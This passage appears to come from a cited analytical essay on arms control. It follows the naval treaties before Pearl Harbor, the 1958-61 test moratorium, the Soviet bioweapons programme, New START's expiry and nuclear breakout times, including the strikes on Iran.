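Japanese naval leaders still wanted to be rid of the treaties. In a war, they planned to wear down the American fleet with submarines and light ships as it crossed the Pacific, then meet it in one decisive battle. Zimm writes that they rehearsed this many times in war games and never found the American fleet quickly enough for the plan to work. If they could not reduce the American advantage at sea, they needed a better ratio to start with. Their designers were also struggling to keep the ships they wanted within the weight limits.

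*Denounced by Japan*, in Papers Past, reported that Japan's Privy Council approved withdrawal from the naval limits in December 1934 and that naval authorities joyfully sent the news by wireless to every squadron. The formal notice reached Washington on 29 December. Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*, replied that countries should have equal security but did not need equal fleets, because their defensive needs differed. He pointed out that the limits still had two years to run and offered to negotiate.

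The negotiations failed when Japan walked out of a new conference in London in January 1936. Its spokesman, quoted in Papers Past's *Japan Withdraws*, called the ratio unfair but said that Japan did not want to match the British and American fleets and would not start a race. He added that the United States was causing unease in Japan by building its fleet up to the treaty limits. The treaties had always allowed this, but it now looked like a threat because Japan had grown used to a smaller American navy.

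In March 1936, Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker agreement without Japan, under which they would exchange information about their naval shipbuilding. The Washington and London limits lapsed on 31 December that year.

Japan had used the notice period to prepare. Its navy began designing battleships far beyond the limits as soon as Japan decided to leave, and in November 1937 it started building the first, *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons and carried 18-inch guns. Japan kept these figures secret, and Allied intelligence still estimated 45,000 tons and 16-inch guns in 1942, according to Zimm. *Yamato*, the first battleship the breakout produced, entered service seven years after the decision to leave and about a week after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor, the American fleet's base in Hawaii.

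The American build-up began earlier and grew much larger. In March 1934, nine months before Japan gave notice, Congress authorised enough ships to bring the navy up to its treaty limits. In 1938 it added about a fifth. In mid-1940, as France fell to Germany, it approved a "Two-Ocean Navy" that would roughly double the fleet's tonnage. Zimm's count of the warships under construction on 1 December 1941 shows the result:

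| | Battleships | Carriers | Cruisers | Destroyers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 5 | 26 | 43 | 82 |
| Japan | 4 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 21 |

### What Japan's planners expected

The Japanese navy had made its own forecast of this race. ibiblio's *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, a history prepared after the war from Japanese military accounts, gives the figures, including the navy's tonnage as a share of the American navy's, with no estimate for 1942, and expected aircraft production.

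| | Japanese tonnage as a share of American | Japanese naval aircraft built | American aircraft built |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1941 | 70 to 75% | | |
| 1942 | | 4,000 | 47,900 |
| 1943 | about 50% at best | 8,000 | 85,000 |
| 1944 | 30% or less | 12,000 | more than 100,000 |

The upper figure for 1941 allows for the many American ships that Japanese officers considered unfit for battle. The decline after 1941 was due to the difference in shipbuilding. Japan planned to add about 130,000 tons a year, doubted that it could manage 200,000, and considered 300,000 the maximum. Japanese planners thought that the United States could build more than three times as much as Japan, or five to six times as much if it converted merchant ships and turned to mass production. The United States already had more than 1.9 million tons under construction or planned, while Japan had less than 320,000.

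These estimates shaped the arguments for war in November 1941. On 1 November the navy minister, Shimada, told the government that the navy had a very good chance in the early stages "with the present power ratio". He said that if Japan kept negotiating and failed, it would have to fight later at a great disadvantage. Three days later Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, said the chance was good provided the war began in early December.

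Sugiyama, the army chief, argued on 5 November that every day of delay made Japan's position worse. He said first that Japan could not keep up with the United States in an arms race, especially in aircraft. He also said that American defences in the Philippines were improving fast, that Japan's enemies were coordinating better, and that by spring the Soviet Union might be able to open a second front in the north. The weather would also become less favourable. He proposed dropping the attack if diplomacy succeeded by midnight on 30 November.

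Japan's leaders therefore saw a window and acted before it closed, much as the theory of preventive war predicts. But few expected a lasting advantage. Shimada warned that the navy could have little confidence of victory if the war reached a third year, and Nagano said that nobody could predict the outcome of a long war. *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009) finds that Japan's leaders hoped to make the Americans fight island by island until they lost the will to go on.

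The attack on Pearl Harbor also achieved less than its reputation suggests. Zimm notes that only eight of the 17 American battleships were there. Japanese aircraft sank five, and the Americans later returned three of those to service. By the second half of 1942 the United States could have sent 15 battleships to sea against Japan's 11.

### Did the treaties create the window?

If the treaties created the window, they must have left the American navy weaker in 1941 than it would otherwise have been, or given Japan an added reason to fight. There is some evidence of both.

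The long halt in battleship building left the United States with an old fleet and a large group of replacements that would all arrive within a few years. If it had added a ship or two every year instead, Japan would have had no obvious deadline for attacking. The ban on Pacific bases left the Philippines exposed, and Sugiyama's complaint about the new defences there suggests that Japan wanted to strike before those defences were ready. The ratio also offended many Japanese officers, who came to see escaping it as a goal in itself.

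But the timing fits poorly. The limits on ships and bases had been gone for almost five years by December 1941, long enough for the United States to build battleships and fortify islands if it had chosen to. While the treaties were in force, it built fewer cruisers and destroyers than they permitted. The treaties may have made Americans feel safe enough to neglect their navy, and Zimm describes the United States as voluntarily keeping to limits in other classes. But the Depression and a general dislike of foreign wars would have discouraged naval spending anyway.

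The treaties also protected Japan from what it feared most in 1941, which was falling far behind the American navy. Under the Washington ratio, its battleship fleet would have stayed at 60 per cent of the American one. Japan's navy gave up that guarantee in the hope of reaching 70 per cent, but without any limits, its planners expected to have only 30 per cent of American tonnage by 1944. If a treaty opened this window, it was mainly because the treaty ended.

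### Did they only delay a race?

Another possibility is that the treaties delayed a naval race that was coming anyway. Anyone who argues this has to explain why the rivalry would have returned whatever the parties had signed, and show that the delay was worthwhile.

The case that a naval race was unavoidable is strong for the years after 1939. Germany's conquests in Europe did far more than the end of the limits to persuade Congress to double the fleet. The Washington Treaty also let a party at war suspend its obligations, and if the others then failed to agree on changes, any of them could suspend theirs too. Britain went to war in September 1939, so even if Japan had stayed in the treaty, the United States could probably have freed itself from the limits by 1940 and built much the same navy. The American surge also depended more on money and fear than on any capacity left unused during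 the halt, so it is a doubtful example of overhang.

The benefits of the delay are clearer than its effect on the risk of war. The powers saved the cost of the battleships they scrapped or never built, and for about fifteen years they avoided the kind of naval race that had damaged relations between Britain and Germany.

Without the treaties, the outcome would have depended on how much Congress was willing to spend. If it had funded a full race from 1922, American industry might have left Japan so far behind that Japan never had a favourable moment to attack. Japan might also have felt the same pressure to strike in the 1920s, before the new American ships were finished. But Congress did not fund all the cruisers the treaties allowed, so it may have been just as unwilling to fund a race, and Japan could then have reached 1941 with an even better ratio to the American fleet than it had.

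### Industry, China and oil

The remaining explanation is that something other than the naval limits caused the war. The United States had about ten times Japan's industrial capacity, and no treaty could have hidden that for long. The two countries were also in conflict over Japan's empire in Asia. This explanation must account for why Japan chose to fight such a strong opponent, and why in December 1941.

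The answer to the first question is mostly oil. After Japan invaded China in 1937, the United States gradually restricted exports of aviation fuel, scrap iron and other materials. When Japanese troops occupied southern Indochina in July 1941, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets in the United States. Record writes that Roosevelt meant to let some oil through because he feared that a complete cut-off would drive Japan to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. But officials in the State and Treasury departments refused every permit, and Japan lost about 80 per cent of its oil supply.

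Lehmann (2009) disagrees about the motive and finds that the embargo was a deliberate part of a strategy dating from the years after the First World War. Whatever the motive, the oil stopped, and the American conditions for restoring trade included Japanese withdrawal from both Indochina and China.

Japan was running out of oil faster than it was losing ground to the American navy. Its reserves would last 18 to 24 months at normal rates of use, and less in a major campaign. In September 1941 the head of its planning board warned that liquid fuel would run out by the following June or July, even with strict limits on civilian use. In November Prime Minister Tojo estimated that it would run out in two years. Even on that longer estimate, Japan's ships would have run out of fuel at about the time its planners expected its fleet to fall to half the American tonnage.

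*Japan's economic warfare in the 1930s and early 1940s* (Okazaki and Okubo, 2024) describes a cycle in which Japanese aggression led to Western sanctions, which led to further aggression. This cycle fits the events of 1941 better than a naval explanation does. It also means the United States was pressing Japan in two ways at once, by building a fleet that would soon be overwhelming and by cutting off the fuel Japan would need if it waited.

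Oil and China do not fully explain the date or target of Japan's attack. Japan could have tried to take the Dutch oilfields while leaving the Americans alone, but according to Record, its leaders believed that moving into Southeast Asia would mean war with the United States anyway. Given that belief, it made sense to hit the American fleet first, while Japan's was still 70 per cent as large, to protect the advance south. The naval balance therefore helps explain why Japan did not wait until 1942. The treaties influenced that balance somewhat, but American choices before 1934 and after 1940 influenced it more.

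A decision from before the embargo helps to separate the two motives. Alexander writes in *The Descent to Pearl Harbor* that army and navy planners agreed on 17 April 1941 that Japan should go to war if the United States, Britain and the Netherlands imposed an embargo, or if the United States increased its pressure to block Japan's expansion to the south. The naval balance was not one of their conditions, although it was already set to turn against Japan because Congress had approved the Two-Ocean Navy nine months earlier.

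## What happened when nuclear and biological limits were broken or ran out?

Japan gave two years' notice before it left the naval treaties, but the Soviet Union announced its return to nuclear testing in 1961 only two days before the first explosion. The Soviet Union also ran a banned biological weapons programme for about 15 years before a defector described it to the West. The last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. None of these nuclear and biological failures led to an attack on a side that had kept to the limits, but the reasons differ, and some would not apply to every technology.

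### The test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

In August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend nuclear tests for a year from 31 October, the date he proposed for opening talks on a permanent ban. He might then extend it year by year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, accepted the date for talks but not a moratorium, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history by a scientist who helped run the American tests. The two sides therefore stopped testing without a treaty or any inspections.

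The United States and the Soviet Union both hurried to test before the talks began. The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, more than twice as many as in 1957, and fired the last on 30 October. The Soviet Union had not tested since March, but it resumed on 20 September with two very large explosions and continued until 3 November, three days after the talks were due to open.

Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union then tested for almost three years, but France tested four times in the Sahara. In spring 1961 the Soviet negotiator warned that French tests might force his country to resume testing, and Moscow later complained that France belonged to the same military bloc as the United States and Britain. American military leaders were urging President Kennedy to resume, and in a July poll Americans favoured doing so by more than two to one. At the end of July Khrushchev told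 John McCloy, Kennedy's adviser on disarmament, that Soviet scientists wanted to test a 100-megaton bomb. He said he had cheered them up by predicting that the Americans would resume first.

On 28 August 1961 the Soviet Union warned aircraft to avoid an area over Siberia. It announced on 30 August that it would resume nuclear testing, and held the first test on 1 September. It carried out 45 tests in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton. The largest yielded about 50 megatons by the usual estimate, although Ogle's history gives 63.

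Kennedy's aide Theodore Sorensen, whom Ogle quotes, thought the Soviet preparations for the tests had begun before Kennedy and Khrushchev met in Vienna in early June, at least three months before the first test. Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared "while we were at the table negotiating with them".

The United States had done much less. It had dismantled most of its testing equipment in Nevada and the Pacific, and on 30 June 1961 it disbanded the military task force that ran the Pacific tests. Officials who wanted to prepare worried that any disclosure would make American diplomats look dishonest. They charged some of the digging in Nevada to a research programme on detecting underground explosions. When reporters wrote about the new tunnels in July, the general in charge said he had been told to do nothing the press could pick up. An open society found it harder to prepare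 for a breakdown than a closed one did, even though preparing broke no promise.

### How long the Americans needed to answer

The United States resumed testing underground about two weeks after the first Soviet explosion. The colleagues who finished Ogle's book after his death attributed this speed more to luck than to planning. During the moratorium, the weapons laboratories had kept experienced people busy on related projects, such as the use of nuclear explosions for civil engineering.

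The teams for atmospheric testing had no similar work to keep them together. Ogle told Time magazine that a Pacific test series normally took two years to set up and that his team was doing it in four months. The first Pacific test took place on 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the Soviet resumption. Several missiles then failed during the high-altitude tests, including one that burned on its launch pad and contaminated the pad with plutonium. The high-altitude tests did not end until November 1962.

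The United States was therefore behind in atmospheric testing for about eight months, and longer at high altitude. This lag mattered less than one might expect from the size of the Soviet series. In July 1961 Norris Bradbury, director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, and his colleague Carson Mark had told the White House that they expected new tests would at best double the yield per pound of the larger American weapons. A panel of scientists that Kennedy appointed found no urgent technical reason to resume testing, although one member, John Foster of the rival Livermore laboratory, pressed for immediate tests.

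Deploying a new design also takes years after a successful test. The United States had a much larger arsenal than the Soviet Union, so eight months of extra test data could not make a disarming Soviet attack possible. Neither side attacked, even though East Germany had closed the border in Berlin in August and Kennedy had sent reinforcements to the city.

A longer moratorium might have done more harm. Ogle's editors argue that the laboratories had certified some weapons without testing them, and that a large part of the American stockpile would have been in serious trouble by the mid-1960s. As weapons scientists, they had a professional interest in testing, and they concede that most of the designs tested in the Pacific in 1962 worked very well. Soviet designers would also have worried about such faults if both sides had kept to the moratorium.

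### Staying ready after 1963

In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban all nuclear tests except underground ones. American military leaders remembered that the Soviet Union had suddenly resumed testing in 1961, and during the Senate hearings they insisted on four safeguards: a vigorous underground test programme, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume the banned tests promptly, and the ability to monitor other countries' testing. In the timing condition, monitoring would reduce detection time and readiness would reduce reaction time.

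The Air Force equipped aircraft to drop test bombs, collect samples and take measurements, and crews practised with laboratory staff in realistic exercises. But as a return to atmospheric testing began to look less likely, the money went elsewhere. The readiness programme effectively ended in 1975, when the Air Force withdrew its support and President Ford deleted the word "promptly" from the safeguard. Neither superpower has tested in the atmosphere since the treaty, including after American readiness lapsed.

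The lapse may have been safe because the treaty still let both sides test underground. According to the National Security Archive, the treaty helped the superpowers develop their arsenals by making underground tests routine. A ban that stopped all weapons development would have given both sides a stronger temptation to cheat, and would have needed more readiness to protect it.

Readiness also had political drawbacks. Perkovich writes in *No Losers* that American military leaders usually want money for other weapons in return for endorsing an agreement. In 1972 Senator Stuart Symington complained that the government was using arms talks "to sandbag the Congress into heavy additional arms expenditures". A rival may also mistake readiness measures for preparations to break out of the agreement.

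In 1978 the Carter administration decided that any complete test ban it negotiated with the Soviet Union should have a limited duration and allow experiments with very small nuclear yields. The experiments would have maintained readiness by keeping designers and test crews in practice, but the two countries never concluded the treaty.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Three years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were among the first to sign the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing, producing and stockpiling such weapons. It came into force in 1975 with no system of inspection. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

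The Soviet government expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, and much of the new work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. Vaccine and weapons research can use similar laboratories, so satellite pictures of a building revealed little about its purpose. Missile silos and battleships are much easier to identify.

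The programme nearly came to light in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised the possibility of a violation in 1980, but for about a decade it lacked evidence strong enough to settle the matter. Some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and nobody from outside could investigate properly until the early 1990s.

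In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the programme. British and American officials confronted the Soviet government privately and obtained visits to some sites. President Yeltsin acknowledged the violation in 1992. But Russia did not open its military facilities to foreign inspectors, and Perkovich still lists the convention among the agreements that Russia did not fully comply with.

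By the timing condition, this was a much worse failure than the test moratorium. Detection took about 15 years, far longer than a state would need to produce a weapon. The United States had given up its own biological arsenal, and its soldiers and civilians had little protection against agents its government did not know about.

Yet the Soviet Union gained little usable advantage from its biological weapons programme. It could not threaten its rivals with weapons whose existence it denied. Biological weapons also work slowly and unpredictably, and a large attack on a NATO country would have risked nuclear retaliation. The Soviet Union collapsed without using the weapons against the West. The programme might have been more dangerous in a major war, when Soviet leaders might have had less reason to worry about retaliation.

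Nuclear weapons therefore protected the compliant side where the convention did not. A country can survive a long undetected violation if it has another way to deter the violator. It would be much more exposed if the forbidden technology could disable that deterrent, or if the country could respond only by building the same technology.

Without inspections, the Soviets also could not verify that the Americans were complying. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Schelling argued that inspection should let the innocent prove their innocence. Proof of American compliance might not have stopped the Soviet programme, but it would have removed one of the reasons for it.

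### New START runs out

New START, a treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, meaning those ready for use on long-range missiles and bombers. It also limited each side to 700 deployed launchers and 800 launchers in total. The Federation of American Scientists explains in *The Aftermath* that the limit on total launchers was meant to prevent a breakout, in which one side quickly exceeds the deployed limits by using its spare launchers.

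The treaty let each side inspect the other's forces and receive regular data about them. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, citing American support for Ukraine, and stopped sending data. The United States then stopped sending its data too. For the treaty's last three years, each country had to rely on satellites and other intelligence to judge whether the other was complying.

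New START's numerical limits largely held. The US government thought Russia may have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during 2024, but the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink* quotes the government's "high confidence" that Russia had not done so on a large scale. Satellites could rule out a large violation, though they couldn't count every warhead.

In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to the treaty's central limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. President Trump said this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied. The Nuclear Threat Initiative quotes him as telling the New York Times in January 2026, "If it expires, it expires". The treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

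The American case against keeping the limits concerned China, which was outside the treaty. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, argued in a speech quoted by the National Institute for Public Policy (2026) that limits from 2010 no longer made sense while China was rapidly expanding its arsenal and Russia was developing weapons the treaty did not cover. Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated New START for the United States, disagreed. In testimony reported in TWZ's *What the Sunset of Key U.S.-Russia Nuclear Deal Could Mean*, she said that another year of limits would not delay any vital American response to China, and would give the United States time to prepare without also facing a rapid Russian build-up.

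Both countries can add warheads quickly because they took many off their missiles to meet the limits and kept them in storage. The Federation of American Scientists gives these estimates:

| | Extra US warheads | Time the US would need | Extra Russian warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land-based missiles | up to 400 | years for some of the silos | about 400 |
| Submarines | 400 to 500 | many months | 200 to 300 |
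| Bombers | up to 800 | days or weeks for those stored at bomber bases | hundreds |

The end of the limits has made an arms race easier to start. If both countries loaded everything they could, their deployed arsenals might nearly double. But this has not opened a window for a successful attack, because neither country could disarm the other. Submarines at sea would survive a first strike and could retaliate. Loading bombers is the fastest option, but live weapons on bombers are more vulnerable to accidents and terrorism.

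The two sides no longer exchange data, so it is harder to establish what they have done since. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would observe the limits as long as the United States did. Negotiators had discussed an informal six-month understanding, but American officials did not confirm it. DiNanno pointed out that the United States had warheads in reserve and could deploy them if the president chose.

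In May the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) still treated a Russian build-up above the old limits as a theoretical possibility. It also wrote that France, Britain and the United States had decided to increase their arsenals, partly out of concern about Russia. In September, according to the Arms Control Association's *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (2026), US defence officials previewed a push for tactical nuclear weapons, which New START never limited.

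Talks have barely started. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that negotiations should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). On 19 November, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Arms Control Association, 2026) notes that their statement contained no steps towards limits and that Xi did not repeat China's usual demand for deep American and Russian cuts before it would negotiate. In December there were still no negotiations on limits, according to the association's editorial *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026).

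Ten months after the treaty expired, neither country had attacked the other. Both face the same uncertainty, and the harm so far has been to their planning. Each had designed its modernisation programme assuming the other would stay within the limits, and now has more reason to prepare for the worst.

### Does arms control bind only the honest?

In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026), a sceptic of arms control, argues that the United States keeps treaties to the letter, and even gives up programmes that might go against their "spirit", while its adversaries ignore treaties when they become inconvenient. She also argues that adversaries use treaties to restrain the American weapons that worry them most. In the foreword, Keith Payne adds that Washington is reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process.

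Perkovich, who favours arms control, accepts that cheating may be less risky for states without opposition parties or a free press. The Soviet biological programme fits this account closely, as does Russia's deployment of a missile banned by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces. The secret test preparations of 1961 also support it, although the Soviet Union had never signed a moratorium.

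Other examples are weaker. Dodge notes that the Soviet Union greatly increased its strategic warheads after the agreements of 1972. But those agreements limited missile launchers, not the number of warheads on each missile, and American warheads multiplied as well. The rules allowed the build-up, just as the Washington Treaty allowed unlimited numbers of cruisers. The United States has also left agreements. Perkovich observes that it has tended to withdraw openly, whereas Russia has cheated, and that Russia was complying with the treaty limiting missile defences when the United States left it in 2002.

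Some violations achieved little. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, that the missile defence treaty prohibited. American satellites found it during construction, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and took the radar down without ever using it. The violation was slow and visible, and the United States had years to respond.

Defenders of arms control also value the information that limits with inspection provide when nobody cheats. Perkovich credits New START and several earlier treaties with making the rivals' forces more predictable. The United States and the Soviet Union once held about 31,000 and 40,000 warheads, and each side later cut its stockpile to roughly 4,000. The end of the Cold War explains much of that fall, but inspections and data let both governments plan for the forces they knew about instead of the largest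 they could imagine.

The two camps also disagree about cause. The strategist Colin Gray, whom Payne quotes, held that arms control succeeds only when relations have improved so much that nobody needs it. Perkovich replies that restraint and better relations can reinforce each other. Jane Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) offers a third explanation, that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, makes adversaries unsure enough about each other to try an agreement. If she is right, rivals can reach agreements before they become friends, but may have only a short time to do so.

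The evidence is biased in both directions. Violations attract more attention than years of quiet compliance, which helps the sceptics. But governments may agree to limit only weapons they can do without, so the modest harm from past violations is a weaker guide to what would happen with a technology that could decide a war by itself. Payne and Dodge want an official team to challenge hopeful assumptions before the government signs an agreement, but they do not conclude that Washington should stop negotiating. Such a team might have objected to the Biological Weapons Convention's lack of inspections in 1972, but Washington would still have needed Soviet consent to add them.

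## Does a short breakout time invite attack?

New START's expiry led to no attack, partly because neither side could have disarmed the other. Iran had no nuclear arsenal to protect it. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, when American intelligence thought Iran could make the uranium for a bomb in under a week. That short breakout time alone doesn't seem to explain the attacks. Iran had been about as close for three years before the first one, and it was not enriching uranium at all when the same two countries attacked again in February 2026.

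### What breakout time measures

In nuclear policy, breakout time usually means how long a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. It leaves out the time needed to build the bomb. Centrifuges raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from below 1 per cent in nature to less than 5 per cent for power stations and about 90 per cent for weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that the time depends on a country's enrichment capacity and on the size and enrichment level of the stock it already has. In its simplest form:

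breakout time = enrichment work still to do ÷ work done per month

Suppose one bomb takes 120 units of work from the start, and a country's centrifuges do 10 units a month. Its breakout time is then 12 months. If it already holds enough uranium with half the work done, the time falls to 6 months. If it also doubles its centrifuges, the time falls to 3 months. An agreement can lengthen breakout time by removing centrifuges, uranium or both.

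American negotiators used this measure in the talks that led to the 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers. The Congressional Research Service's 2024 edition quotes two former officials on the reasoning. Robert Einhorn recalled the Obama administration's argument that Iran should not have plants that would let it break out faster than other countries could intervene. Jon Wolfsthal wrote that the one-year goal was meant to leave time for an international response. The negotiators had started with the time needed for a response and worked back to the number of centrifuges. The agreement never mentions a year, but the figure became what a State Department official called "an important political yardstick" for judging it.

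The yardstick covered only an open breakout, in which Iran would use plants that inspectors already knew about. The US government thought Iran was more likely to use secret ones. Corey Hinderstein, who helped carry out the agreement, argued that the secret route would take longer but that detecting it could also take much longer. Neither the US government nor the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, has publicly described evidence of secret enrichment in Iran.

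Breakout time also excludes the work of turning the uranium into a usable weapon. A state must still convert the uranium to metal, shape it and surround it with explosives that compress it evenly. The Iran Primer's *U.S. Intelligence on Iran's Nuclear Advances* puts the time needed to produce a warhead and fit it to a missile at several months to more than a year.

### From a year to a week

The 2015 agreement limited Iran's centrifuges and capped its stock at 300 kilograms of uranium gas enriched to 3.67 per cent. President Trump withdrew the United States in May 2018. In July 2019 the IAEA first verified that Iran was exceeding the limits, and in February 2021 Iran ended the extra monitoring the agreement required. Official American estimates of Iran's breakout time changed as follows.

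| | Material for one bomb | Finished weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agreement took effect | 2 to 3 months | about a year |
| Under the agreement | at least a year | about a year |
| Spring 2022 | as little as a week | about a year |
| March 2023 | 10 to 15 days | several months |
| May and June 2025 | probably under a week | 3 to 6 months |
| After the June 2025 strikes | unclear | 9 to 12 months |

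The last two figures for a finished weapon come from people who described US intelligence to Reuters, according to JNS (2026). The sources of the other figures are clearer than the assumptions behind them. General Mark Milley, for example, did not explain how he reached "several months" in 2023.

The agreement gave the world at least four times as long to react by the first measure, but changed little by the second, because Iran needed about a year to design and build a weapon and could do that while it enriched. The agreement made enrichment take as long as the rest of the work. Enrichment on that scale takes place in large plants that inspectors can visit, while a small team could work on the explosives in an ordinary building.

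Some of the loss was permanent, because an agreement can remove centrifuges and uranium but not experience. State Department officials said that if Iran had returned to the original limits, its breakout time would have risen but stayed below a year, because its engineers had learned to run better centrifuges.

A one-week breakout time also makes inspection harder. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that IAEA guidelines call for checking highly enriched material every month. A state that needs a week could in principle finish between two visits. More frequent visits and foreign intelligence could close that gap. Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence official, argued in 2021 that Iran was unlikely to try because Washington would almost certainly notice. For the next three years, Iran stayed within weeks of producing enough material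 for a bomb but did not produce it.

### Why June 2025?

Israel and the United States did not attack Iran while the agreement's limits on enrichment held. Those limits were due to start expiring in January 2026, so a critic could argue that the agreement had only postponed the danger. But if the limits had stayed in force until then, Iran's breakout time would have begun to fall from a year instead of from a few days.

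The collapse of the agreement explains much more. After the American withdrawal, Iran installed more centrifuges, enriched uranium to 60 per cent and let inspectors see less. By November 2024 it had enough material, if enriched further, for "more than a dozen" weapons. This made its rivals more afraid and gave them less information to judge whether their fears were justified.

Neither the collapse nor the short breakout time explains the date of the attack, since both went back to 2022 at the latest. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, spoke of a "clear and present danger", but the public American assessment in 2025 was that Iran was not building a weapon. Evidence of work on a bomb would explain the timing better. American assessments had by then stopped repeating that Iran was not doing the key work, but that omission is weak evidence. Wark, in *The "hardest decision" for pre-emptive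 war*, suggests that opportunity may have mattered more. Iran was weak, Israel could surprise it, and Israel could hope to bring in the United States by arguing that Iran was not negotiating seriously.

The second attack is even harder to attribute to a short breakout time. On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel launched a wider campaign that killed Iran's supreme leader and struck command centres, air defences and missile sites, as well as nuclear facilities. Yet AFP's *Iran was not rebuilding nuclear enrichment, US intelligence finds* (2026) quotes the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, as writing that Iran had made no effort to rebuild its enrichment capability since June. According to the same annual assessment, Iran intended to recover from the damage, so its rivals may have wanted to act before it could, while the programme was far behind where it had been a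 year earlier.

### What the strikes changed

The first strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. The US Defense Intelligence Agency initially assessed that they had set the program back only a few months (Price, Jalonick and colleagues, 2025). The later estimate that Iran would need 9 to 12 months to build a weapon implies that the strikes added about half a year. The 2026 war did not change that estimate. According to Arab News' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, further delay might require destroying or removing the highly enriched uranium itself. The Arms Control Association warns in *The U.S. War on Iran* that this could require ground operations at several sites.

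The bombing left inspectors knowing less about Iran's nuclear programme. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when the bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes how, in November 2026, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material. Inspectors have also been unable to verify 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran's foreign minister said in March 2026 that the enriched uranium lay under rubble and that Iran had no plan to recover it.

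A truce on 7 April led to a memorandum in June, in which Iran again promised not to develop nuclear weapons. American officials said the memorandum required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, according to the Associated Press's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). But in November Iran told the IAEA that it would not discuss new inspections while President Trump was threatening to bomb its nuclear sites. Later that month, Webindia123's *Iran-US negotiations stalled over uranium enrichment dispute, mediators warn of renewed conflict* (2026) reported that talks had stalled over what to do with the stockpile. At the start of December, Iran probably needed longer to make a bomb than before the strikes, but its rivals were less likely to notice if it tried.

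### Iraq, China and North Korea

In 1981 Iraq was years from a bomb. It had bought a research reactor, Osirak, from France and put it under IAEA safeguards. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium, which, like enriched uranium, can be used in nuclear weapons. Israel bombed Osirak on 7 June, before the reactor began operating. The Israeli government argued that bombing it later would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. The timing of the raid therefore depended on when the reactor would start, and had little to do with how soon Iraq could have a weapon. Iraq went on to build a secret enrichment programme, which inspectors discovered only after the Gulf War of 1991. Historians still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder for one.

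The United States faced a much shorter deadline with China. In 1963 the Kennedy administration asked whether Moscow might help to stop the Chinese programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson and his advisers decided that they would rather let China test than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested on 16 October. An American intelligence estimate in August had judged that the test would probably come after the end of the year, so Washington had less time than it thought. A war with China would have been very damaging, and a State Department study had argued that a small Chinese arsenal would do little to change the balance of power.

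North Korea announced in March 1993 that it was leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, which requires three months' notice, and suspended its withdrawal with one day left. The Clinton administration prepared plans in 1994 to bomb the reactor at Yongbyon, but millions of people in Seoul lived within range of North Korean artillery. The two governments instead agreed to freeze the reactor in return for fuel oil and new power stations. That deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea revived its old notice and declared that it would leave the treaty the next day. A notice period gives almost no warning if a party can suspend it and resume it years later. No country attacked North Korea, even after it tested a bomb in 2006.

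| Decision | Rough time to a bomb | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States and China, 1964 | a month, though Washington expected longer | no attack |
| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | years | attack |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | months | deal |
| United States and North Korea, 2003 | months | no attack |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, June 2025 | 3 to 6 months | attack |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, February 2026 | 9 to 12 months | attack |

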